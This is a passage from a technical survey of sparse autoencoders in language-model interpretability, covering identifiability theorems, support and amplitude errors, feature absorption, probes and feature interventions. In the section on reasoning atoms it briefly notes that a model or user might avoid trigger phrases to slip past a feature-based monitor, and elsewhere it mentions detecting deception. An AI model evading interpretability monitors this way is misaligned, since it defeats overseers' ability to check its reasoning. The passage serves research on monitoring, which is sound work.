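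The errors described in earlier sections can also be identical in every run. In the three-atom example, the lasso selects the same absent feature every time. Uniform shrinkage does not lower the agreement between runs either, because it does not affect MCC. An SAE with too few active atoms may also learn similar mixtures of features in every run. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* makes the more general point that each SAE design builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and that these affect which concepts it can recover. Changing the seed does not change those assumptions. Comparing SAEs of different designs would be a harder test, though they could also share a bias.

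### One dictionary, several codes

Most of these scores compare dictionaries. Two runs could learn the same dictionary and still describe an activation with different atoms. Take four unit atoms in a plane,

$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=(0,1),\quad d_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,1),\quad d_4=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1,2),$$

and the activation $(3,3)$. One encoder could return 3 for each of the first two atoms, and another could return $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ for each of the last two. Both codes are exact and use two atoms, but they have no atom in common.

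Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, turn this construction into a theorem. For some dictionaries, every continuous encoder with at most $k$ active atoms has an alternative that satisfies the same bound on reconstruction error but chooses a different support on some inputs. The theorem doesn't show that SAEs learn such dictionaries, and the one in the proof is extreme because all its atoms lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions.

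The usual way to exclude such cases is the restricted isometry property, which nobody can check for a large dictionary because it covers every possible set of atoms. Nelson and colleagues propose an approximate version, aRIP, which considers only supports that occur in the data. For any two observed supports, it requires the dictionary to nearly preserve the length of every code on their union. To estimate how far a dictionary is from this, they use a quantity that for unit atoms simplifies to

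$$R(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\neq j\in S}\langle d_i,d_j\rangle^2 ,$$

the total squared overlap of an atom with the others in $S$, averaged over the atoms. To save computation, they take $S$ to be the $2k$ atoms with the largest pre-activations on one input.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. Both SAEs must satisfy aRIP with a constant $\delta<1$. The observed supports must be varied enough to separate every atom from the others, and the strengths must vary enough within each support. Every reconstruction error must also be below some small length $\tau$. The codes can then differ by at most

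$$\frac{2\tau}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

plus a term for the remaining difference between the dictionaries, and both terms vanish as $\tau$ goes to zero. The first term has the same form as the earlier L2 bound for a known dictionary. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

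The theorem does not cover the SAEs they trained. With 40 active atoms and activations of length 1, its conditions require $\tau$ to be below about 0.007, even if every other constant takes its most favourable value, but the typical error on Pythia-160M was about 0.4.

The theorem also assumes that each SAE's amplitudes are the least-squares values on its own support, as after a refit. The refits on a fixed support showed that trained encoders do not satisfy this assumption. If reconstruction were almost perfect, aRIP would force the amplitudes on a given support to be nearly right. But at a reconstruction error of 0.4, amplitude errors are another source of disagreement between SAEs, which the theorem leaves out.

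### What iSAE improved

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ coefficients with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty on $R(S)$. The third version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-step encoder with five learned iterations, similar to those of ISTA. They trained each version with several seeds, matched the atoms of each pair of runs, and divided the number of atoms that both runs selected by the number that either selected. They repeated the comparison with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) in place of the encoder.

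| Data | SAE | Squared error | Atom cosine | Support overlap, encoder | Support overlap, OMP | Code difference, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
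| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The code difference is the L2 distance between two runs' matched codes, divided by the average length of a code.

On synthetic data the improvement was almost complete. TopK failed there partly because of the test's design. About half of the true coefficients were negative, and a TopK SAE cannot use the same atom for both positive and negative coefficients. The AbsTopK rows show another case of the amortisation gap. Two runs learned nearly the same atoms, but their encoders' supports overlapped by 0.49, while OMP on the same two dictionaries gave supports that overlapped by 0.91.

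On Pythia the gains were smaller and less consistent. With 40 active atoms per input, two TopK runs with an overlap of 0.40 share about 23 atoms, and two AbsTopK runs with an overlap of 0.63 share about 31. As intended, the penalty lowered the dictionary's $R(S)$ from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.103 expected for random atoms. But it reduced the encoder's overlap while increasing OMP's. On the vision model DINOv2, it increased both.

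On Pythia, the encoders also agreed more than OMP did, the reverse of the synthetic result. OMP chooses atoms one at a time, so a small difference between dictionaries can change its first choice and then all the later ones. A one-step encoder may react less to such differences, so its higher agreement doesn't mean its codes are more accurate.

Support agreement and code agreement can also rank methods differently. Two runs of iSAE-ME had slightly less support overlap than two runs of TopK, 0.38 against 0.40, but their codes differed much less, 0.30 against 0.49, probably because the iSAE-ME runs disagreed mostly about weak atoms. On Pythia, iSAE-ME had the lowest reconstruction error of the four methods but also the lowest support overlap, so better reconstruction did not make the support more reproducible.

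### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong atoms

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) proves that even a perfect reconstruction can leave the support undetermined. The proof starts from the fact that language models often produce a few extremely large values. In the middle layers of the models studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the activation variance along a single direction $v$.

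Suppose that an activation is just $av$, with $a>0$. One atom along $v$ reconstructs it, and so does a pair of atoms tilted away from it in opposite directions:

$$d_\pm=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u,\qquad av=\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_++d_-),$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $v$. The sideways parts cancel. Every angle $\theta$ below 90° and every choice of $u$ gives another exact solution, so infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct this direction perfectly. Two of them can have almost perpendicular atoms.

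The amplitudes are just as arbitrary. At $\theta=60°$ each atom has a coefficient of $a$, and at 80° each has about $2.9a$. At 80°, removing one atom leaves a squared error of $8.3a^2$, while removing both leaves only $a^2$, so by this measure either atom looks far more important than the signal they produce together.

Delisle and Tan found this pattern in trained SAEs. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 atoms whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 atoms chosen at random. The dominant direction also inflates the reconstruction score. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

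An L1 penalty would break the tie in the simple case. The coefficients in an exact reconstruction of $av$ must sum to at least $a$, and they reach this minimum only if every active atom points along $v$. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important atoms that recurred in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error hardly changed. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored between 95% and 100% on all eight models in that comparison. The penalty therefore makes some of the atoms more reproducible, even though it biases the amplitudes. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that TopK depends more on the seed.

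However, the SAEs trained with the penalty did not learn the simplest decomposition, a single atom aligned with $v$. At the strongest setting, atoms only partly aligned with $v$ still made up 73% of the top 50, and their total number had grown from 65 to about 1,300 per run. The penalty did lead different runs to learn mostly the same partly aligned atoms.

Subtracting the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also avoids the problem. In the affected models, this raised recurrence among the top 50 atoms to between 73% and 99.5%. Recurrence across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the dominant direction explains why the most important atoms were so unstable but not why many ordinary atoms fail to recur.

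### Is there a true support?

All of this assumes that some set of features is truly active, which may not be the case for real activations. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle. A dictionary of eight atoms spaced evenly around the circle can describe any time using at most two neighbouring atoms, and the same dictionary rotated by 10° can do so equally well. At midnight, one dictionary might use one atom while the other uses two. Both codes give the right time, and nothing in the activation makes either support the correct one.

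Nelson and colleagues similarly describe SAEs as covering a curved surface with flat patches. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies the best dictionaries for data that did not come from sparse codes. Training can find a good dictionary for such data too, so finding one is not evidence that the activations came from a sparse code.

A second doubt concerns superposition, the main reason for learning a dictionary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, Goodfire, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and it proposes studying a network's own neurons without a learned dictionary. One of its examples is InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's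 neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the apparent superposition to the original architecture and weak tools.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents neurons in language models as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Researchers at Anthropic reached a related conclusion in the first part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*. According to the summary in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once to the residual stream, the running sum that a model's layers read from and write to. This leaves open whether the same neuron serves unrelated concepts on different inputs.

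If neurons are the right units, much of the recovery problem disappears. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the atoms and coefficients for that part of the sum are known. The support would still depend on a cutoff, because many neurons have small but nonzero activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer of one model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. A stricter limit on the increase in loss would require keeping more neurons.

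The number of neurons needed may also be too large for a short description. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. The case against superposition is recent and disputed. Even if it holds for neurons, it does not rule out sparse features in the residual stream that combine the outputs of many neurons.

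### If the dictionary is only a convention

Even if no dictionary is the true one and researchers choose one because it is useful, a code can be wrong relative to that dictionary and a stated rule. If the rule is to find the best reconstruction with at most 64 atoms, an encoder that picks worse atoms makes a support error, and one that gives its chosen atoms the wrong coefficients makes an amplitude error. Mendoza-Smith estimated both errors in this sense by comparing an encoder with OMP, without knowing any true features.

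The question about amplitudes has a more definite answer than the one about support. If the dictionary and support are fixed and the selected atoms are linearly independent, least squares gives a single set of amplitudes. The support may be ambiguous even when the dictionary is fixed, as in the example of four atoms in a plane. However, amplitudes from different dictionaries are not comparable. In that example, the same activation could be decomposed into two features of strength 3 or two of strength 2.24.

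Some statements do not depend on the choice of atoms. The tilted pairs in Delisle and Tan's proof always add up to $av$, whatever their angle, and any good dictionary for the circle gives the same time of day. Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features often fail to recur between runs while the subspaces they span largely do. Delisle and Tan's own evidence that subspaces recur is weaker. They compared the subspaces spanned in different runs by groups of atoms partly aligned with the dominant direction. In GPT-2, the agreement score was 0.68, where random subspaces would score 0.59. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it was 0.36, where random subspaces would score 0.04. The groups in Qwen clearly had something in common, but most of the space they spanned depended on the seed.

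## Which error matters more for detecting a feature?

A researcher can label some inputs by hand, such as texts about Italy, and check whether an atom detects them, even if nobody knows the model's true features. The simplest detector flags an input if the atom's coefficient exceeds a threshold, $\hat h_i>t$. For detection, support errors usually do more harm than amplitude errors. Missed activations do the most harm, because no threshold can flag an input on which the atom is inactive without flagging every other input too. Amplitudes matter mainly because they can help separate true activations from spurious ones.

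### What a new threshold can fix

A detector's ROC curve plots its recall against its false positive rate (how often it flags inputs that lack the feature) as the threshold $t$ varies. If an SAE multiplies all of an atom's coefficients by a positive factor $a$, the threshold $at$ flags the same inputs that $t$ flagged before, because $a\hat h_i>at$ exactly when $\hat h_i>t$. The ROC curve therefore stays the same. An atom whose amplitudes are all 30% too low is as good a detector as one with correct amplitudes, once the threshold is also lowered by 30%. Subtracting a constant from every coefficient does no harm either, except to activations so weak that they fall to zero.

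This holds for one atom at a time. A monitoring system that applies the same threshold to thousands of atoms will miss more activations of the atoms with the most shrinkage. Choosing a separate threshold for each atom requires labelled examples of each feature.

By contrast, if the atom misses 10% of the inputs that contain the feature, its coefficient on them is zero, as it is on almost all inputs without the feature. Recall then can't exceed 90% unless the detector flags every input. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random input with the feature scores higher than a random input without it, counting ties as half. Here it is at most 0.95.

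Other amplitude errors depend on which features are active together, and these can change the order of the inputs. In an earlier example, a method that missed a second feature estimated the first feature's strength as 1.2 instead of 1 whenever both were present. An input with only the first feature, at strength 1.1, would then rank below an input with both features, where the first has strength 1. This swap doesn't harm detection, because both inputs contain the first feature. Detection gets worse when an input with the feature ranks below one without it. For example, interference might produce readings of up to 0.3 when the feature is absent, while other active features sometimes lower a true strength of 1 to 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would then miss the lowered activations, and reducing it to 0.2 to catch them would let in false ones.

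### Rare features

Suppose that a feature is present on 1 token in 10,000, and that its atom is active on 90% of those tokens and on 0.1% of all the others. A million tokens then include 100 with the feature, of which the atom detects 90, and 999,900 without it, of which the atom wrongly flags about 1,000. Precision is

$$\frac{90}{90+1000}\approx8\% ,$$

so about eleven out of twelve flags are false.

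Higher recall would hardly improve precision. Detecting all 100 tokens would raise precision only to 9%, whereas reaching 50% would require a false positive rate of 0.009%. The AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common the feature is. It is 0.95 here, and it would also be 0.95 if the atom had no false positives. If all 65,536 atoms of a dictionary had a false positive rate of 0.1%, each token would have about 66 spurious atoms in its code on average.

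Thresholding the amplitudes can remove spurious activations. Suppose the detected true activations have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the spurious ones between 0 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.3 removes all the spurious activations and keeps 63 of the 100 true ones. Shrinkage does not change this result, because subtracting 0.2 from every coefficient only moves the threshold to 0.1 and leaves the same 63 tokens. But if the encoder returned the same strength for every activation, no threshold could raise the precision above 8%. A spurious activation is therefore often a repairable support error when spurious activations have lower amplitudes than true ones.

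### Absorption

One common cause of missed activations is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced to the sparsity penalty. It arises when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can use one fewer active atom by building "starts with S" into the atom for "short" and leaving the general "starts with S" atom inactive on that word.

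Their proof describes a whole range of such solutions. Let $p$ be the direction of the general "parent" feature and $q$ that of the specific "child" feature, both of unit length and perpendicular. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the child's atom absorbs:

$$w_p=p-\delta q,\quad w_q=q,\quad d_p=p,\quad d_q=q+\delta p .$$

An input with the parent alone has the code $(1,\,0)$. An input with both features has the code $(1-\delta,\,1)$, and its reconstruction, $(1-\delta)p+q+\delta p=p+q$, is exact for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty on that input is proportional to $2-\delta$, so the loss is lowest at full absorption ($\delta=1$), where the parent's atom is inactive whenever the child is present.

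The atom $d_q$ in this proof grows longer as $\delta$ increases, which makes its coefficient smaller than it would be in an SAE with unit-length atoms. The conclusion still holds with unit-length atoms, because the coefficients then sum to $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. A better encoder would not help, because the sparsest representation of $p+q$ in the absorbed dictionary uses one atom.

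Training finds these solutions in practice. Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with four atoms on four perpendicular features, and it recovered them perfectly when the features were independent. They then made one feature (the child), present on 5% of inputs, appear only with another (the parent), present on 25%. The parent's atom stopped responding when the child was present, which limits its recall to 80%.

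In a variant where the parent's strength varied, absorption was only partial:

| Parent's true strength | Child's true strength | Parent's atom | Child's atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child lowers the parent's reading by about 0.78. This is an amplitude error when the parent's strength is 1 and a support error when it is 0.75. Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the reading of the parent's atom still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when the child was present.

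Chanin and colleagues studied SAEs for language models using a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the atom for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", although a linear classifier on the raw activation classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. An atom for "short" activated instead. Its cosine with the classifier's direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's, but its coefficient was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating the "short" atom damaged the model's spelling far more than ablating any other atom. After they removed the classifier's direction from the atom, ablating it had no significant effect.

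They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the main atoms don't activate at all and a single other atom dominates. Adjusting the sparsity did not solve the problem. Sparser SAEs tended to have first-letter atoms with high precision and low recall, less sparse ones tended to have atoms with low precision and high recall, and none matched the linear classifier. This makes it hard for a researcher to detect something like deception, because an atom can look right on every example that activates it and still miss other examples in no obvious pattern.

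### A perfect match that never activates

An atom can also be inactive when the features have no hierarchy. Bal tested this on the toy network described earlier, which stores 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal matched each feature to the atom with the largest absolute cosine to its direction and counted a cosine of at least 0.90 as recovery. For each feature, Bal then checked whether the matched atom was ever active on inputs containing only that feature.

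Bal ran two further tests to measure what the atom does. In the ablation test, Bal set the atom's coefficient to zero. Ablation specificity is the ratio of the resulting fall in the feature's output to the average change in the other features' outputs. In the steering test, Bal forced the atom on for inputs without the feature. Steering specificity is the ratio of the resulting rise in the feature's output to the average change in the other features' outputs.

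The better SAE, with $k=4$, recovered all 22 features, yet two of the matched atoms were inactive on all 500 test inputs. Their cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998, so a stricter cosine test would not have excluded them.

Both cases have the same explanation. Features 1 and 8 point in almost opposite directions in the toy network (cosine −0.9998). Atom 78 lies along feature 1's direction, so it is active on every input with feature 1, and its ablation specificity for that feature is 535. Feature 8 pushes the atom's pre-activation below zero, so the ReLU sets its activation to zero. But the absolute cosine ignores sign, so atom 78 is also feature 8's best match. Its ablation specificity for feature 8 is exactly zero because ablating an inactive atom changes nothing.

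An atom can have the right direction for steering a feature and still be useless for detecting it. Giving atom 78 a negative coefficient, which the SAE itself never does, raises feature 8's output with a specificity of 310. Across the two SAEs that Bal audited, five such matches between a feature and an atom pointing the opposite way never activated, but their steering specificities ranged from 143 to 310.

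Other atoms were probably active when feature 8 was present, so the result does not show that the SAE failed to represent it. A feature that is present on 5% of inputs, with strengths uniform between 0 and 1 and a direction of about unit length, contributes about 0.017 to the activations' average squared length. Leaving it out completely would produce a larger error than the average squared reconstruction error of 0.0106 in Bal's runs with the same settings. Matching by signed cosine might have found an atom that detects feature 8.

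The numbers for the worse SAE, with $k=13$, are unstable. In the first run, 17 of the 22 matched atoms never activated. Bal describes these in the abstract as 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 test, but in the text identifies only one of the 17 as having passed, with a cosine of 0.92. After Bal retrained the SAEs with a fully deterministic procedure, 18 features passed, and three of their atoms never activated. With a Windows build of the same software, 19 features passed, and four of their atoms never activated. The extra case was an atom so close to the TopK cutoff that rounding errors determined whether it was active.

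This is one small study of a synthetic network, with one training run per SAE in the final audit. The five opposite matches involve only three distinct pairs of features. Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had a match even at a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven atoms never activated. With so few cases, the true rate of matched atoms that never activate could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. The check itself does carry over to other networks and takes almost no work. It consists of running the encoder on inputs known to contain the feature and seeing whether the atom is active.

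### Right atom, wrong name

Some apparent detection errors come from the label rather than the code. Ma and colleagues examined atoms that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, which other researchers had taken for reasoning features. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they took the 100 atoms with the largest difference in activity and, for each atom, inserted a few of the words that activate it most strongly into ordinary text.

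Between 45% and 90% of the atoms responded, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, occurred for 23% to 66% of the atoms in the main experiments.

They then had a language model look for counterexamples for 248 of the remaining atoms. It wrote text that activated the atom but contained no reasoning, and rephrased reasoning so that the atom barely activated. None of the 248 met their criteria for a reasoning feature. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down".

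As detectors of reasoning, these atoms make both kinds of support error. But an atom that responds to "Let's break down" may detect that phrase well, in which case its support is right and only its name is wrong. The counterexamples came from a deliberate search of up to ten rounds per atom, so they show that the atoms can fail but not how often they fail on ordinary text. The possibility of failure is still enough to matter for monitoring, because a model or a user might avoid the phrase.

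### Probes over many atoms

A researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that combines many coefficients, instead of relying on a single atom. This can repair support errors. In the partial absorption example above, the child atom's coefficient contains the information missing from the parent atom's. Adding 0.61 times the child's coefficient to the parent's gives 1.00, 0.99, 0.89 and 0.77, close to the parent's true strengths of 1.00, 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75.

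The same thing works more generally. Let $w$ be the weights of a linear probe on the raw activation. Since $y=D\hat h+b+(y-\hat y)$, its score is

$$w^\top y=\sum_i (w^\top d_i)\,\hat h_i+w^\top b+w^\top(y-\hat y) .$$

A probe on the code with weights $w^\top d_i$ therefore gives the same score whichever atoms the encoder chose, apart from the last term. If the reconstruction is good in the direction $w$, a wrong support does not matter for a probe that can use all the atoms. This is also why a code may offer no advantage, since a linear probe on the raw activation can use the same information without any reconstruction error.

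The advantage has been hard to find on real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 atoms whose average coefficients differed most between the two classes. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five kinds of probe on raw activations, then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the pool.

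Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUC when data were plentiful and balanced, and brought no consistent gain when data were scarce or the classes unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression on raw activations in a direct comparison. SAE probes did better with more atoms and with less sparse SAEs, as one would expect if several atoms are needed to cover the cases that each one misses.

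In one of their cases, the best single atom for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. An atom with no false positives would have an AUC of 0.64 if it missed 72% of the positive examples. The atom was inactive on the French phrase itself, so it evidently detected the English words rather than the concept.

Using few atoms can occasionally help. One data set labels sentences as grammatical or not, and about a quarter of its labels differed from the majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, a single atom that responds to ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than a 128-atom probe or a probe on raw activations, probably because it was less able to fit the wrong labels. All three were about equally accurate on the full test set.

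Barin-Pacela and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with DL-FISTA, their method without an encoder. They used eight text-classification tasks and three random seeds.

| Input to the probe | Gemma-2-2B, mean accuracy | Pythia-70M, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 95.79% | 92.38% |
| SAE codes (TopK for Gemma) | 94.63% | 92.21% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% | 92.21% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks and made about 22% fewer errors on average. It also beat raw activations on six of the eight tasks, but its overall lead was only 0.17 percentage points. DL-FISTA uses its own dictionary and its own inference method, so we cannot tell from this result whether better supports, amplitudes or atoms made the difference.

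Those tasks do not test new combinations of features, where a probe on raw activations should be weakest. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data by withholding some combinations with feature 1 from training. With 100 features and at least 1,000 training samples, accuracy on the withheld combinations was 88% for a probe on DL-FISTA codes, 68% for a probe on raw activations, and below 68% for probes on SAE codes. A probe on raw activations can learn to rely on the features that accompanied feature 1 in training, while a probe on accurate codes can use feature 1's own coefficient instead.

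However, detecting a single feature does not require a good decomposition. With 10,000 synthetic features, a linear readout trained on the true strengths had an MCC of only 0.07 over all features, but its output for feature 1 separated the two classes with an AUC of about 0.93. Someone who has labels for one concept can often train a detector for it directly. The case for accurate supports is strongest for concepts that have no labels, or that may later appear alongside different concepts.

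### Discarding the amplitudes

A direct way to measure how much amplitudes add is to binarise the code, replacing every positive coefficient with 1, and see how much worse a classifier performs. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) binarised the unit activations of an image-recognition network before training a linear classifier on them. The loss in performance was negligible, and almost zero for the last hidden layers.

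*On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) found the same for sparse codes on general classification data. When the codes had many more dimensions than the inputs, binarising sparse codes did not reduce accuracy, while binarising dense codes reduced it by about 0.4 percentage points. Its models learned with binary codes from the start, so they could adapt to the restriction, which an already trained SAE cannot do.

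For SAEs on language models, Kantamneni and colleagues report that binarising the coefficients "does not significantly help" their probes. They were testing for an improvement because Gallifant and colleagues had reported good results with binarised codes, so this result is weaker evidence about how much the amplitudes contribute.

All of these tests use many coefficients at once, so they understate how much information binarising would lose for a single atom. The choice of 64 active atoms out of 65,536 can carry up to about 728 bits without any amplitudes, but a single binarised atom carries at most one bit. It also allows only one threshold, which for the rare feature above would give a precision of 8%. Binarising also gives a spurious coefficient of 0.05 the same weight as a true one of 2, so the remaining support errors do more harm.

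Researchers disagree about whether an atom's strength should carry meaning. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches atoms to human-labelled concepts using only whether each atom is active. If an atom's strength distinguishes several concepts, the paper counts that as a failure to separate them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that showing an atom is active exactly when a concept is present does not fully explain the atom. A full explanation must also account for how strongly the atom is active, or claim that the strength has no significance. To test that claim on its own networks, the paper restricts every unit to two values, chosen to do the least damage, and measures the loss on the task. At a fixed total size, the restriction generally did less damage to networks with more nonzero weights.

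Whether a detector can ignore amplitudes depends on what it is meant to detect. In the synthetic test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the label is whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5, and feature 1 is present in every test input with a new combination of features. Half of those inputs are positive, so knowing the support perfectly would do no better than guessing. FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 97% accuracy, and everything above 50% had to come from the amplitudes. A monitor that should respond to strong anger but not to mild irritation would face the same problem if the model represents them as different strengths of one feature.

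## Which error matters more for intervening on a feature?

Researchers intervene on a feature by editing the activation and running the rest of the network on the result, either to test whether the model uses the feature or to change what the model does. Errors in the code affect only edits that depend on the code, and one common edit doesn't. In edits that do, a support error can leave a feature untouched or push it the wrong way, while an amplitude error usually makes the edit too weak or too strong. Amplitude errors can also change the edit's direction when it involves several atoms.

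### Four kinds of edit

Assume the atoms are correct, so the activation contains feature $j$ as $h_jd_j$. Let $e_j=h_j-\hat h_j$ be the amount by which the encoder underestimates the feature's strength. A missed feature has $e_j=h_j$, and a spurious one has $e_j=-\hat h_j$.

Steering by addition adds $\alpha d_j$, where the researcher picks $\alpha$. Ablation subtracts the feature's estimated contribution. Clamping sets the coefficient to a chosen value $c$. Patching replaces the coefficients of a group $G$ of atoms on one input, the recipient, with their values on another, the donor. The last column of the table gives the actual edit minus the edit that the true code would have produced.

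| Intervention | Edit to the activation | Error in the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | $\alpha d_j$ | none |
| Ablation | $-\hat h_jd_j$ | $e_jd_j$ |
| Clamping | $(c-\hat h_j)d_j$ | $e_jd_j$ |
| Patching | $D_G(\hat h^{\text{donor}}-\hat h^{\text{recipient}})_G$ | $D_G(e^{\text{recipient}}-e^{\text{donor}})_G$ |

These formulas do not change the rest of the activation, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some implementations instead replace the activation with the edited reconstruction, which adds $\hat y-y$ to every edit. If the SAE explains 84% of the activation's squared length, this extra vector is 40% as long as the activation. It includes the code's errors on all atoms, even those unrelated to the edit.

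Addition uses neither the estimated support nor the estimated amplitude, so it can work with an atom that the encoder never activates. In Bal's toy network, for example, some atoms steered a feature without detecting it. Addition can still go wrong if the atom or $\alpha$ is chosen badly.

Ablating a missed feature does nothing, because its coefficient is already zero. A researcher who sees no change in the output might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature. Ablating a spurious feature subtracts something the activation never contained. An amplitude error usually does less harm. In Bal's test, a refit raised the amplitudes of an L1 SAE by 22.5% on average. If the encoder gives an atom 1/1.225 of its refit value, ablation removes about 82% of the atom's contribution. The measured effect would be too small but would probably still be in the right direction.

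This ranking applies to features of similar strength. Missing a feature of strength 0.1 leaves a strength of only 0.1 in the activation, while underestimating a feature of strength 2 by 30% leaves 0.6.

A support error on one atom can also make the ablation of another inaccurate. In the earlier example of two features with strengths 1 and 0.5 and a cosine of 0.4, a least-squares fit that missed the second feature gave the first a strength of 1.2. Ablating the first atom then removes 20% too much. The error is hard to notice because the remainder, $-0.2d_1+0.5d_2$, is perpendicular to $d_1$, so a linear readout along that atom returns zero. After a correct ablation, the readout would be 0.2 because the second feature overlaps with the first.

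Clamping a feature to $c$ leaves it at strength $c+e_j$, so the error is $e_j$ for every value of $c$, the same as for ablation. The error therefore matters less when $c$ is large. If the encoder misses a feature of strength 1, clamping it to 0 leaves it at 1, and clamping it to 100 gives 101.

Patching depends on the difference between a feature's estimated strengths on the donor and recipient inputs, so equal errors on both cancel. If an L1 penalty subtracts 0.2 from the estimated strength of an atom that is active on both, the patch is still correct. Errors on only one input don't cancel and can even reverse the patch. Suppose a feature has strength 1.2 on the donor and 1 on the recipient, so the correct patch adds 0.2. If the encoder misses the feature on the donor, the patch subtracts 1. If the encoder finds it but estimates its strength as 0.8, the patch subtracts 0.2.

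### When amplitude errors change the direction

In general, the direction of an edit depends on the amplitudes as well as the support. Amplitude errors change only the edit's strength when a researcher ablates a single atom, or when all the amplitudes in a group are wrong by the same positive factor.

Suppose a patch should add one unit of each of two perpendicular atoms, but the encoder assigns them amplitudes of 1 and 0.5. Both atoms are correct, yet the edit is 79% as long as it should be and points 18° away from the right direction. Missing the second atom would turn the edit by 45°, so a missed atom is the extreme case of an unequal amplitude error. The L1 penalty also causes unequal relative errors. When it shrinks strengths of 10 and 2 to 9 and 1, as in the earlier example, it turns the ablation of both atoms by 5°.

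Even an edit to a single atom can have a similar problem, because an edit usually covers several tokens. If the encoder underestimates the atom's amplitude on some tokens but not others, the edit has the right direction at each token, but its relative strength across tokens is wrong.

Multiplying the whole edit by a factor corrects its length but not its direction. For a small edit $\Delta$, the change in any one output of the model is approximately

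$$g^\top\Delta ,$$

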